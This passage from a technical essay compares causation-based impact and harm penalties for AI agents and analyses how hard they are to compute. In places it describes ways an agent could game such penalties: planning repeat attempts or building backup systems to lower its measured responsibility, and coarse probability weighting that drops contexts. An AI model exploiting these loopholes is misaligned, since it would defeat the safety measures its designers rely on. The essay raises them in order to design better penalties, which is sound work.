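| What the cat does | Probability | Does the breakage depend on the swing? | Is the swing an actual cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
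| leaps | 0.9 | no | yes |
| stays put | 0.1 | yes | yes |
| expected penalty for swinging | | 0.1 | 1 |

If swinging its arm saves time worth half as much as a vase, the robot therefore swings it under the dependence penalty but keeps still under the causal penalty.

The causal penalty also has a drawback. Suppose the robot can get through a room only by breaking one of two identical vases, and the cat threatens only one of them. The dependence penalty is 0.1 for breaking the threatened vase and 1 for breaking the safe one, so the robot breaks the threatened vase, as the owner would want. The causal penalty is 1 for either vase, so the robot has no reason to prefer one over the other. A designer could use a mixture of the two penalties, which would keep the preference without reducing the penalty for breaking the threatened vase to almost zero.

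The formula also gives the same penalty for any value the agent causes, whether the robot spills a cup of water or a bathtub full. An agent that was a small part of a cause gets the same penalty as one that acted alone.

### Degree of responsibility

To remedy the second problem, Hana Chockler and Halpern (2004) proposed the *degree of responsibility*, which measures how pivotal an event was for the outcome. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) defines a version for agents. For any cause that includes at least one of the agent's actions, let $m$ be the number of the agent's actions in it, and let $k$ be the number of events in the cause plus the number of variables we hold fixed in the contingency. The agent's responsibility is the largest value of $m/k$ over all such causes,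 or 0 if there are none.

Applied to earlier examples with the 2015 definition, this gives:

| Case | Cause | Held fixed | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| the robot breaks the vase, no cat | the swing | nothing | 1 |
| arm and cat hit at once | both blows | nothing | 1/2 each |
| a chest that needs two robots to push | either push | nothing | 1 each |
| an election won by 17 votes to 2 | any 8 of the 17 votes | nothing | 1/8 for each of the 17 |
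| the arm hits first, the cat is the backup | the swing | the cat's not hitting | 1/2 |

Each voter now gets a much smaller penalty than someone who decides an election alone. The degrees don't have to add up to 1, as the chest example shows, so this method doesn't divide up a fixed total penalty.

The last row shows a problem for an impact penalty. (Triantafyllou and colleagues let only actions into a contingency, so the row treats the cat's strike as an action.) Holding the cat back counts as one more change, which halves the robot's responsibility. If we multiply each verdict in the illustrative penalty by responsibility, the robot's expected penalty is $0.9\times\tfrac12+0.1\times 1=0.55$. If a dog stands ready behind the cat, we have to hold both animals back, and the robot's responsibility drops to a third when both would have struck. The but-for test was given up because backups reduced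 the penalty, and that problem has partly returned. A designer could avoid this by counting only the events in the cause and ignoring the contingency. Each voter would still receive an eighth of the full penalty, and the robot would receive all of it.

### Harm and the default utility

Definitions of harm are the closest published work to such a penalty. Harm is narrower than impact because it requires somebody to be worse off. Measuring harm therefore requires knowing what people value, and impact penalties were meant to avoid the need for most of that knowledge. But the definitions of harm do include a way to get from a causal verdict to a number.

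Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start from a *contrastive* form of the 2015 definition. Instead of saying that $X=x$ caused an outcome, they say that $X=x$ rather than $X=x'$ caused outcome $o$ rather than $o'$. The test is the same as before, except that we name the alternative action and the outcome it leads to under the contingency. They add a utility $u$ for each outcome and a *default utility* $d$, the level below which an outcome counts as bad. An event $X=x$ harms a person if

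- H1: the actual outcome $o$ has $u(o)<d$;
- H2: for some $x'$ and $o'$ with $u(o')>u(o)$, $X=x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$.

It *strictly* harms the person if, in addition,

- H3: the outcome that $x'$ would really have led to, with nothing held fixed, is no worse than $o$.

The default utility separates harming from failing to benefit. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so H2 holds, but nothing entitled him to them. If we set the default to Robin's utility without the clubs, H1 fails and Batman has done no harm. The same equations describe a diner who leaves no tip. Beckers and colleagues think he harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters can count on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects a tip.

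H2 is needed because a default can be unattainable. For example, good health is the natural default even for a patient whose disease allows only temporary relief. A successful operation leaves the patient below that default, but no alternative would have left the patient better off, so the surgeon has done no harm.

Their main example for AI is a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its lane. The system's standard allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, and the collision is 8 seconds away. The system steers into the safety fence and injures Bob, who would have come off much worse if it had done nothing. Let $B$ mean that a car blocks the lane, $F$ that the system steers for the fence, and $FH$ and $BH$ that Bob's car hits the fence or the stationary car:

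$$F=B,\qquad FH=F,\qquad BH=B\wedge\neg FH.$$

Bob's utility is 1 if he hits neither, 0.5 if he hits the fence, and 0 if he hits the stationary car.

| Intervention | $FH$ | $BH$ | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (what happened) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $F\leftarrow 0$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $F\leftarrow 0$, $BH\leftarrow 0$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These equations are nearly the same as those for the robot and the cat. Because Bob's car did not hit the stationary car, we may hold $BH$ at 0, and then steering into the fence is a cause of Bob being injured rather than unhurt. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, the system harmed him. But H3 fails, because doing nothing would actually have led to the utility of 0 in the second row. So the system did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can say that the harm was justified.

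Bob disagrees. He says the system could have alerted him, and he would then have swerved round the obstacle. If we give $F$ a third value for alerting the driver, and Bob is right about his driving, that alternative leads to a utility of 1 with nothing held fixed, so he has been strictly harmed. The definition makes clear what the two sides disagree about, but it doesn't settle who is right. A penalty based on this verdict therefore depends on which actions the agent's model includes, and a manufacturer who leaves out the alert also removes the verdict of strict harm.

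Under H3, an agent is excused only if its action led to a better outcome than the alternative would have. The robot that broke the vase before the cat could is not excused, because the vase would also have been broken if the robot had stood still, which is no worse than what happened. The robot therefore strictly harmed the owner.

### Putting a size on harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn this into a quantity. In a given context, the harm of $X=x$ compared with an alternative $x'$ that leads to $o'$ is

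$$\max\bigl(0,\ \min(d,\,u(o'))-u(o)\bigr),$$

and the harm of $X=x$ is the largest such value over all the alternatives and outcomes for which the contrastive causal claim holds. The inner minimum means that nobody owes more than the default, and nobody owes more than they could have delivered. Suppose Alice's meal costs \$100, the utility of a tip is the tip divided by 100, and the default is 0.2. She has only \$5 in cash and leaves \$1. The harm to the waiter is $0.05-0.01=0.04$, and not $0.2-0.01$. For the car and Bob the harm is $1-0.5=0.5$. The broken vase, if it is worth 1 to its owner and the default is a whole vase, gives a harm of 1 whether or not the cat leaps.

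To deal with uncertainty, they add up the harm over contexts, each multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability:

$$\sum_u w(\Pr(u))\cdot\text{harm in }u.$$

If $w(p)=p$, this is ordinary expected harm, and for the swing it equals the causal penalty of 1. The illustrative penalty differs mainly in covering many variables instead of one person's utility, and in comparing the action with one default action instead of all the alternatives.

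Beckers and colleagues allow other weights because people don't take small probabilities at face value. In one of their examples, driving at 80% of the speed limit halves a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident, yet most people want a driverless car that drives at the limit, even after learning the figures. A weight that rounds tiny probabilities down to zero reproduces this preference. But such a weight would be dangerous in an agent's penalty, because it applies to each context separately and the modeller decides how finely to divide them. Suppose the robot's model distinguishes a thousand moments at which the cat might leap, each with probability 0.0009, and $w$ treats anything below 0.001 as zero. The contexts in which the cat leaps then drop out of the sum, leaving only the one in which it stays put, which has probability 0.1. If $w$ leaves that probability unchanged, the penalty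 for the swing falls from 1 to 0.1.

When an action affects several people, the obvious step is to add up the harm to each. With a suitable default, this differs from adding up utilities. Suppose five hospital patients will die without transplants, and a healthy man called Billy walks past. Killing him for his organs would save five lives and end one. But if everybody's default is their present state of health, taking Billy's organs harms Billy, and leaving him alone harms nobody. Beckers and colleagues also sketch an extra penalty for policies that concentrate harm on a group the designer has listed in advance.

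### Harm compared with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, fix a default action instead of a default utility. Their definition takes what happened, works out which contexts are compatible with it, replays those contexts with the default action, and counts how much better off the person would have been. For action $a$, default action $\bar a$, circumstances $x$ that the action can't affect, and outcome $y$, the harm is

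$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\ U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\},$$

where $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome under the default action and $U$ the person's utility. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities exchanged. Before acting, the agent averages $h$ over the outcomes it expects. This is a but-for comparison, and with standing still as the default, the expected harm of the robot's swing is 0.1.

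They then subtract the harm from the agent's objective, in what they call the *harm-penalised utility*:

$$V=U-\lambda h.$$

The constant $\lambda$ is the agent's harm aversion. An action's expected utility, minus that of the default action, provably equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. An agent that only maximises utility will therefore do one unit of harm if it brings more than one unit of benefit. With the penalty, the agent will do so only if it brings more than $1+\lambda$ units of benefit.

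An investment example shows why the comparison with a default action matters. Alice has \$80 in the market and expects an average return of \$100, with a standard deviation of \$100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, make a clever trade that adds \$10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the \$80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies by 20. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, although the trade can only help Alice. It rescales or cancels her investment, depending on how much it dislikes risk, because it treats market swings as its own doing. An assistant that penalises harm makes the clever trade once $\lambda$ is above about 12. An impact penalty that uses the starting state as its baseline has the same fault as the variance penalty, because it penalises the agent for changes that other people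 make.

Richens and colleagues prove that a designer can't, in general, get the same result by writing a reward that marks certain outcomes of certain actions as bad. For any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, the relation between actions and outcomes can change so that the objective selects a needlessly harmful action, meaning that another action is at least as good for the person and does less harm. The proof assumes that outcomes matter enough to the person that the action alone doesn't determine how well they fare. The result holds even if the agent retrains after the change. The harm-penalised utility never selects a needlessly harmful action for any $\lambda>0$, but the agent needs a causal model to compute it.

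For preemption, Richens and colleagues use a *path-specific* version of harm. We choose which causal paths to include and replay the context with the default action. Across each excluded arrow, the effect still receives the value its cause actually had. In the vase model, we exclude the arrow from $RH$ to $CH$. When the arm stays still, $RH$ becomes 0, but the equation for $CH$ still uses its actual value of 1. So $CH=1\wedge\neg 1=0$, the vase survives, and the harm is 1. They apply the same step to a thief who steals Bob's golf clubs just before another thief would have.

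### Choosing paths or choosing contingencies

Both groups can therefore conclude that the robot did harm, though each objects to the other's method. Beckers and colleagues accept that the right choice of paths can reproduce the effect of holding variables at their actual values. But Richens and colleagues don't say how to choose the paths, which gives the modeller "a significant extra degree of freedom to tailor the results obtained".

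They also object to the default action, since an agent that takes it can never do harm. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. The doctor harmed nobody if following the guidelines is the default. Making no treatment the default instead would mean that a hospital that treats nobody does no harm. The two sides also reach different figures for two treatments with equal recovery rates.

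Richens and colleagues reply that the default action is a point of comparison and doesn't imply moral approval. Every action is harmless compared with itself, just as a drug has no effect compared with the same drug. To find out whether the medicine hurt the allergic patient, we compare it with no treatment, whatever the guidelines say. They view the choice of paths the same way. Statisticians who estimate a treatment's effect along certain paths also have to choose the baseline and the paths, because the definition of the effect doesn't specify either.

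They support this with two stories that have the same equations. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which stops Eve, a better thief, from stealing two. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't reach Eve, shoots Bob so that he dies without pain. Intuitively, Alice harmed Bob in the first story but not in the second. Richens and colleagues get these answers by excluding the path through Eve in the first story and including it in the second. A single formula produces the same answer for both stories unless the default utility differs between them.

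Their own objection is that free choice of contingencies produces false positives. Richens and colleagues hold that a harmful action must be an actual cause of something bad, but that not every such cause is harmful. A soldier is drowning in a river that two enemy sharpshooters are watching. If his officer swims out to him ($R=1$), the first one shoots, and if the officer stays on the bank, the second one does. The soldier lives only if the officer comes and nobody shoots:

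$$S_1=R,\qquad S_2=\neg R,\qquad D=\neg R\vee S_1\vee S_2.$$

The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The first does not shoot, so the 2015 definition lets us hold $S_1$ at 0. If we then send the officer into the water, nobody shoots and the soldier lives. Staying on the bank is therefore a cause of the death, even though no rescue could have succeeded. With survival as the default, it is also a harm.

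The officer's choice is a switch, like the choice of road for the heavy parcel. Lee and Bareinboim's definition doesn't count him as a cause, because both shots depend on his choice and neither can serve as a witness. (It would count him if the model had a variable for whether the first sharpshooter was at his post.) So the example counts against the 2015 definition more than against basing harm on actual causation, and Beckers and colleagues say that most of their account carries over to other definitions. As written, the model also fails to make the second sharpshooter's bullet a cause of the death, because the soldier dies whenever the officer stays on the bank.

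A default utility has a problem that changing the causal definition doesn't fix. Suppose the robot has a third option, to block the cat. If it swings, it breaks the vase before the cat arrives, and if it stands still, the cat breaks the vase. The owner is equally badly off in both cases, so any default utility that makes the swing harmful also makes standing still harmful, since blocking the cat would have saved the vase. Like the agent that took the sushi off the belt, a robot with this penalty has a reason to stop other people and animals from changing anything its designers value. Richens and colleagues make the same point with Alice, who keeps her golf club, and Bob, whom Eve then robs because he has no club in his hand. Making standing still (or keeping the club) the default action removes the problem, which is why the illustrative penalty takes its contingencies from one side and its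 default action from the other.

Measuring harm against a default utility can also miss damage that somebody else repairs. If Alice steals \$100 from Bob and a colleague who sees it gives him \$100, Bob ends up at his default utility, so H1 fails and the theft does not count as harm. An impact penalty with a separate variable for the theft would still apply to Alice.

For a penalty, the designer has to choose the paths in advance, as with a normality ranking. Richens and colleagues suggest excluding paths that run through other agents' actions when measuring the intrinsic harm of an action. As a standing rule for a penalty, this would create a serious loophole. Suppose a robot falsely tells a visitor that a vase is worthless, and the visitor throws it away. If we exclude the path through the visitor, we hold the visitor's action fixed, so the vase is lost whatever the robot says, and the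 robot receives no penalty for a loss it caused by deception. Under the 2015 definition, we don't have to hold anything fixed, and the robot's statement is then a but-for cause of the loss.

Richens and colleagues remark that applying Beckers and colleagues' definition to the soldier is somewhat like computing the harm over every set of paths and taking the largest. Using the largest value, a designer could penalize the agent in both the doomed vase and deceived visitor cases without having to choose paths, but would also penalize the officer and the parcel router.

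### When agents act on what they observe

In several of these stories the backup is another agent that watches and responds. Triantafyllou and colleagues account for such responses in their definition of a cause. They take a standard model in which several agents act step by step, each seeing only part of the state, and rewrite it as structural equations. At every step, each agent has an *information state* containing whatever it bases its next action on.

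Two stories about poison motivate the change. In the first, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water before dinner, and takes each one unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons the water at the first chance and leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. To save the victim, we have to prevent the first poisoning and also make sure that the assassin still refrains at the second chance. The but-for test therefore makes the cause a pair, the poisoning and the later decision not to poison. It seems absurd to count that decision as part of the cause of death, and the 2015 definition avoids doing so by treating the decision as a contingency.

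The 2015 definition gives the wrong verdict in the second story. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and the assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead. The definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death because the victim would live if the poison stayed in the wine and the antidote were moved there too. But the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote, so the victim would have died either way.

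Triantafyllou and colleagues begin with a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have changed the outcome, and divide it into a cause and a contingency. An action belongs to the cause if the agent would have been in the same information state in the imagined world, and to the contingency otherwise. In the first story, the second decision belongs to the contingency, because the assassin would have been looking at clean water. In the second story, changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so no smallest set includes the bodyguard's action.

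The definition also gives the right answer about the vase if we treat the cat as an agent. The set must include both the swing and the cat's restraint. The restraint belongs to the contingency because, without the swing, the cat would have seen an intact vase, so the swing is the cause. For the same reason, the first of the two AI systems that back each other up is a cause of its own share of the work. The router is not a cause, since no other agent acts in that example and the choice of road makes no difference by itself.

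The definition has two flaws that matter for a penalty. Only actions can be in the contingency, so if a falling shelf would have broken the vase anyway, there is nothing to hold fixed and the robot receives no penalty. The definition also still counts the officer on the riverbank as a cause. We can save the soldier only by changing the officer's choice and keeping the first sharpshooter from firing, and the definition lets us put the sharpshooter's not firing in the contingency.

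Triantafyllou and colleagues also change the measure of responsibility. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, an assassin who would have tried again after failing has a responsibility of 1/2, while one who would have tried only once has a responsibility of 1. An agent could therefore lower its penalty by planning to try again if its first attempt at damage failed. Triantafyllou and colleagues stop counting an agent's own actions in the contingency, so both assassins get 1. They also average over every combination of cause and contingency for the outcome, with weights the user chooses, instead of taking the largest value. A combination whose cause includes none of the agent's actions counts as zero, so an agent that takes part in more of the causes tends to bear more responsibility. Other agents' actions still count in the contingency, so an agent that builds a separate system as its backup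 would still halve its responsibility if the model treats that system as another agent.

They tested the definitions on a card game between two teams of two, with 50 games at each of five sizes, looking only at games that the team under study failed to win. In one setting, this team takes 12 actions per game. In most of those games, the 2015 definition placed at least 2 actions in a cause that the new standard places in the contingency, and the but-for test misplaced at least 3. Correcting such errors changed the two players' total responsibility by 50% to 112% in the most extreme games, depending on the measure. The choice of definition therefore affects who is penalized, but the test takes the new standard as given, so it can't establish that the standard is right. Even a short game can have many causes. In one five-round draw, the team could have won through 19 combinations of cause and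 contingency, even though the search covered only combinations of up to four actions.

### An application to drug doses

Triantafyllou and colleagues work out responsibility after a game has ended, with full knowledge of the cards and of every player's policy. Beckers and colleagues test their measure on stories. Richens and colleagues go further and use their penalty to choose an action. They used a model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic aripiprazole, fitted to randomised trial data, to find the best daily dose, with zero as the default. Without a penalty the best dose is 19.3 mg, and with $\lambda=100$ it is 17.3 mg. Giving up 2% of the drug's average effect reduces the expected harm by 90%, and giving up 0.2% halves it.

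This is a calculation on a fitted model, not a trial of an agent acting in the world, and its penalty uses the but-for test. With one action and one outcome, there are no intermediate events to hold fixed, so the 2015 definition and the but-for test agree. The result still shows that a penalty for harm with a large $\lambda$ can change a decision with little loss in task performance. It doesn't cover cases where something else would have done the same damage.

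## What the computation costs

Most of an agent's actions, unlike the drug dose, reach their effects through intermediate events. To compute a penalty based on actual causation, the agent then has to check whether *some* contingency reveals a dependence. It can stop as soon as it finds one, but if there is none, a simple search has to try every contingency.

### Counting contingencies

If we test whether one variable in a model of 20 binary variables caused the value of another, 18 variables remain. Under the 2015 definition we may hold each of these at its actual value or leave it alone, which gives $2^{18}=262{,}144$ contingencies, few enough for a computer to check quickly. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions we may hold each one at 0, hold it at 1 or leave it alone, which gives $3^{18}$, or about 387 million. The 2005 definition also requires the effect to persist when we release any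 of the held variables and force any of the others back to their actual values. This takes up to $2^{18}$ checks for each contingency, or up to $6^{18}\approx 10^{14}$ in total.

An agent that plans ahead needs a copy of every variable for every time step. Ten variables over 20 steps become 200 variables, and the 2015 test then has $2^{198}\approx 4\times 10^{59}$ contingencies to check. At a billion per second, checking them all would take about $10^{43}$ years.

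We can ignore some contingencies, because under the 2015 definition holding a variable at its actual value changes nothing unless the variable lies on a route from the action to the effect. In the vase model only $RH$ and $CH$ lie on such a route, so there are four contingencies to try instead of eight. Suppose that in the larger model each variable affects only variables at the next step, and that the action comes at the first step and the effect at the last. The nine other variables at each of those two steps then drop out, but $2^{180}\approx 1.5\times 10^{54}$ contingencies remain, which is too many to try one by one.

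### Complexity classes

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by how the worst-case time needed to answer them grows with their size. A question is tractable, roughly, if the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size (*polynomial time*). A question is in *NP* if every "yes" has a short proof that we can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes much longer. The standard example is *satisfiability*, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. For questions in *co-NP*, every "no" has such a proof. A question is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other question in it. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete question, and most researchers believe none exists.

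The class $\Sigma_2^P$ contains harder questions, which ask whether some choice works against every reply. Even if someone shows us the right choice, we still have to check it against all the replies. $\Pi_2^P$ is to $\Sigma_2^P$ as co-NP is to NP. *DP* is the class of questions that combine an NP question with a co-NP question. For example, the largest group of mutual friends in a network has exactly ten members if there is a group of ten (the NP question) and no larger group (the co-NP question). $D_2^P$ combines $\Sigma_2^P$ and $\Pi_2^P$ questions in the same way. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) introduced $D_2^P$ to classify the 2005 definition.

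Clause AC2 requires that a suitable contingency exist. Under the 2015 definition, we can check a proposed contingency by recomputing the model once, so AC2 is in NP. Under the 2005 definition, the contingency must also satisfy the sufficiency condition for every selection of variables, which puts AC2 in $\Sigma_2^P$. Clause AC3 requires that no proper subset of the candidate cause satisfy the other clauses, which adds a co-NP question under the 2015 definition and a $\Pi_2^P$ question under the 2005 definition. AC3 adds no computation when the candidate cause is a single event.

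Each question in the table is complete for the class shown:

| Definition | Single cause, binary model | Single cause, general model | Joint cause, binary or general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NP | $\Sigma_2^P$ | does not arise |
| 2005 | $\Sigma_2^P$ | $\Sigma_2^P$ | $D_2^P$ |
| 2015 | NP | NP | DP |

Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved the results for the 2001 definition in a 2002 paper. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues proved those for the 2005 definition, and Halpern proved those for the 2015 definition. Halpern does not treat binary models separately, but his proofs that the problem is hard use only two-valued variables, so restricting the 2015 definition to binary models doesn't make the problem easier.

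His proof for single causes shows where the difficulty lies. Imagine that a robot has not pressed a master button ($X_0=0$). Pressing it would light $n$ lamps, and an alarm sounds if the button is pressed and the lit lamps match a pattern described by a formula $\psi$:

$$X_i=X_0\ \ (i=1,\dots,n),\qquad Y=X_0\wedge\psi(X_1,\dots,X_n).$$

To test whether the robot's not pressing the button caused the silence, we set $X_0\leftarrow 1$, and we may hold any of the lamps at their actual value, off. Each choice of lamps to hold assigns true or false to each variable of $\psi$. For example, if $\psi$ requires exactly one of two lamps to be lit, pressing the button lights both and the alarm stays silent, but if we also hold one lamp off, the alarm sounds. In general, not pressing is a cause if and only if $\psi$ is satisfiable, so a fast test for 2015 causes that worked on every model would also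 be a fast test for satisfiability.

### Why two values help the 2001 definition

Deciding causation under the 2001 definition is only NP-complete in binary models, even though that definition also has a condition about every subset of variables. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues say that in binary models we can drop the subsets and check only that the effect occurs when $X$ returns to its actual value within the contingency. As stated, this is wrong for the vase model, which is binary. If we hold the arm still, the vase breaks if and only if the cat leaps, so the cat's leap would pass the shortened test. The 2001 definition excludes it by forcing $CH$ back to 0.

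A more careful version of the shortcut works. If a binary model has a witness for $X$, it has one in which restoring $X$ to its actual value also restores every variable outside the contingency. Forcing those variables to their actual values then changes nothing, so one recomputation is enough.

We can find such a witness by starting from any valid one and adding variables to its contingency. In the world where $X$ is changed, some variables outside the contingency keep their actual values, and the subset condition lets us add them at those values. The others have changed. Because each variable has only two possible values, restoring $X$ either returns each of these to its actual value or leaves it as it was. Those that stay as they were have the same value whether $X$ is changed or restored, so we can add them to the contingency at that value without changing anything else.

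The argument fails when a variable can take three values. In the example of the sensor that counts hits, $N=R+C$ was actually 2. If we hold the cat back, $N$ is 0 when the arm stays still and 1 when it swings. Swinging the arm neither returns $N$ to 2 nor leaves it at 0, so we have to check explicitly what happens when we force $N$ back to 2. The 2005 definition also has a condition about every part of the contingency, which remains even when all variables are binary.

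### Degrees and expectations

Computing an event's degree of responsibility takes only a little more computation than testing whether it is a cause. The degree depends on the smallest number of changes that makes the event decisive. That number cannot exceed the number of variables, so we can find it by repeatedly halving the range of possible answers, which takes about 5 steps for 20 variables and 8 for 200. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues show that for single causes under the 2005 definition, the question at each step is in $\Sigma_2^P$, the same class as the test for causation.

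Chockler and Halpern's *degree of blame* is the closest of these quantities to the penalty, because it averages responsibility over the situations that an agent considers possible before it acts. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows who. That marksman has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has blame 1/10. Computing blame requires many tests of causation, which can run in parallel because none depends on another's result.

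That result assumes the situations come as an explicit list. If an agent is uncertain about 30 independent yes-or-no facts, it faces more than a billion contexts and has to sample them. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, 738 samples are enough to estimate the probability that an action is a cause to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. But a disaster with a probability of one in 10,000 would be missing from 93% of sets of 738 samples. Impact penalties are partly meant for disasters of this kind, so the agent would have to look for them separately.

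### Fault trees

The results so far are about the worst case over all models, and models with a special structure can be easier. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, study one kind that engineers use in aerospace and nuclear power. A *fault tree* breaks a system's failure down into combinations of smaller failures, using only AND and OR. Their example is a lock in Utrecht that lets migrating fish through. The public can watch an underwater camera online and ring a doorbell, and the lock's operator can also watch. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails ($E$), or if both the public ($P$) and the operator ($O$) fail to act:

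$$F=E\vee(P\wedge O).$$

For fault trees, deciding whether a given set of events is a cause takes polynomial time under the 2015 definition and is NP-complete under the other two. (A summary in the paper's introduction swaps the 2005 and 2015 results, but the theorem and its proofs agree on this version.)

The 2015 definition is easy to check on a fault tree because it never needs a contingency. A fault tree contains no NOT, so preventing one failure can't cause another, and holding a failure at its actual value can only help keep the system from working. We can therefore remove the candidate events, see whether the system still fails, and check that removing only some of them would not prevent the failure. If all three failures happen at the lock, the causes are $E$ together with $P$, and $E$ together with $O$.

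This is the but-for test applied to sets of events. It can handle two robots that hit a vase at the same instant, but it can't handle preemption, because the equation $CH=C\wedge\neg RH$ needs a NOT, which isn't allowed here. The 2015 definition becomes fast to compute by excluding the cases that were the reason to use it in an impact penalty.

There is a second limit. The theorem is about checking a given set, whereas a penalty for parts of causes has to find out whether the agent's action belongs to *any* set that is a cause. That question is NP-complete even for fault trees. To see why, take a formula $\psi$ and replace each negated variable $\neg x_i$ with a new variable $y_i$, so that the result, $\psi'$, has no NOT. Then let the system fail if

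$$(a\wedge\psi')\vee(x_1\wedge y_1)\vee\dots\vee(x_n\wedge y_n),$$

and suppose that all the basic events happened. The event $a$ is part of a cause only if we can remove other events until the failure depends on $a$. This requires $\psi'$ to be true while no $x_i$ and $y_i$ are both present, which is possible if and only if $\psi$ is satisfiable.

The worst case may be rare in practice. Under the 2001 definition, an event in a fault tree is a cause if a path of actual failures leads from it to the top and no AND gate on the path shares an input with an OR gate on the path. Without the second condition, a single sweep down from the top would find every cause in linear time. Caltais and colleagues report that only 10 of 54 real fault trees in a benchmark contain any path with such a pair of gates. Their algorithm for the 2001 definition takes time of order $|E|^2|V|+2^p|E|$, where $|V|$ is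 the number of nodes, $|E|$ the number of connections and $p$ the number of these pairs, so it is fast when $p$ is small. For the 2005 definition, they found nothing much better than trying every path. Finding every cause under the 2015 definition also takes exponential time in the worst case, because there can be so many. In the election won by 17 votes to 2, any 8 of the 17 votes form a cause, so there are 24,310 causes.

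### Short chains and few direct causes

Lee and Bareinboim restrict the shape of the model instead, and they allow NOT. Let $n$ be the number of variables, $d$ the largest number of values a variable can take, $k$ the largest number of direct causes of any variable, and $L$ the length of the longest causal chain. Their algorithm checks productive actual causation in time

$$O\bigl(n^2\cdot d^{\,O(k^L)}\bigr).$$

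For fixed $k$ and $L$, this is polynomial in $n$ and $d$. The algorithm saves time by storing the answer for each intermediate variable instead of recomputing it. It also saves time by considering, for each path from the cause to the effect, only witnesses upstream of some variable on that path, since no others can influence the path's variables.

The exponent comes from counting the variables upstream of the effect. There are at most $k$ direct causes, $k^2$ causes of those, and so on up to $k^L$. With $k=3$ and $L=5$, the total is at most 363. The exponent therefore grows exponentially with the length of the chains, rather than in proportion to the product of $k$ and $L$.

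The theorem is still useful for wide, shallow models, such as a warehouse with thousands of shelves where anything the robot does to a shelf has only a few further consequences. Doubling the number of shelves would multiply the bound by only four. The theorem helps little with long forecasts, because each time step makes the chains longer. With 20 steps and $k=3$, the bound on the number of upstream variables is far larger than the 200 variables in the model, so it adds no limit beyond the size of the model itself.

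Lee and Bareinboim timed their method on random binary models with up to 20 variables, using 50 models for each setting and stopping any run after 10 seconds. When no variable had more than three direct causes, the median time at 20 variables was under a second. Their programs for the 2015 definition, Beckers and Vennekens's definition and counterfactual NESS all exceeded the 10-second limit beyond about 12 variables. Their method's speed advantage shrank as variables had more direct causes.

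The longest chains in the sparse models had between 5 and 10 links, so the theorem's bound was larger than the whole model and can't explain the speed. The comparison also puts the 2015 definition at a greater disadvantage than a test of single causes would, because the program for that definition looked for any joint cause containing the event by going through sets of variables. Checking for such a joint cause is right for a penalty on parts of causes, but there are faster ways to do it than listing sets.

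With no limit on $k$ and $L$, Lee and Bareinboim show only that checking their definition takes at most polynomial memory, which still allows exponential time. They leave open whether the problem is in $\Sigma_2^P$, as it is for single causes under all three Halpern–Pearl definitions.

### Handing the search to a solver

Programs called SAT solvers search for values of the variables that make a logical formula true, and they rule out large groups of combinations at once instead of trying each one. They often solve formulas from engineering with many thousands of variables, although no known solver is fast on every formula. Caltais and colleagues cite a 2019 publication by Alexander Pretschner and others that uses SAT solving to check the 2015 definition in binary models.

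The 2015 test for a single cause translates directly into such a formula. Fix the context, set $X=x'$, require that the effect does not happen, and for every other variable require that

$$V_i=f_i(\text{direct causes of }V_i)\quad\text{or}\quad V_i=v_i^*,$$

where $v_i^*$ is the variable's actual value. In words, each variable either follows its equation or keeps its actual value. If the solver finds an assignment, the variables that broke their equations form the contingency. If it proves that there is none, $X=x$ is not a cause by itself.

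For the robot and the vase, we set $R=0$ and $V=0$. The equation for $V$ then forces $RH=0$ and $CH=0$. $RH$ follows its equation. $CH$ does not, because the cat leapt and nothing stopped it, but the assignment is still allowed because 0 is the actual value of $CH$. The solver has therefore found the contingency we used before. For the 200-variable forecast, the formula contains about 200 such requirements, and nobody has to write out the $2^{198}$ contingencies.

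The 2005 definition can't be encoded in one formula of this kind unless $\Sigma_2^P$ equals NP, which most researchers doubt. A program could instead use one solver to find a candidate contingency and another to search for a part of it that fails, repeating until a candidate has no failing part. Joint causes under the 2015 definition need further searches to check that no smaller set would suffice.

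Another approach is to limit the search, as Triantafyllou and colleagues did by checking only combinations of up to four actions. For a team that takes 12 actions, this leaves 793 of the 4,095 sets of actions to check. But the limit can change the result. Every cause of the 17–2 election victory consists of 8 votes, so a search that stopped at four would find no causes and assign no responsibility to anyone.

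### Every action at every step

One could reply that useful causal models are small. The vase example needs five variables, and most of the real fault trees avoid the awkward pairs of gates. This reply works well for someone investigating an accident, who has one outcome to explain, a few possible causes to check and perhaps a week to do it.

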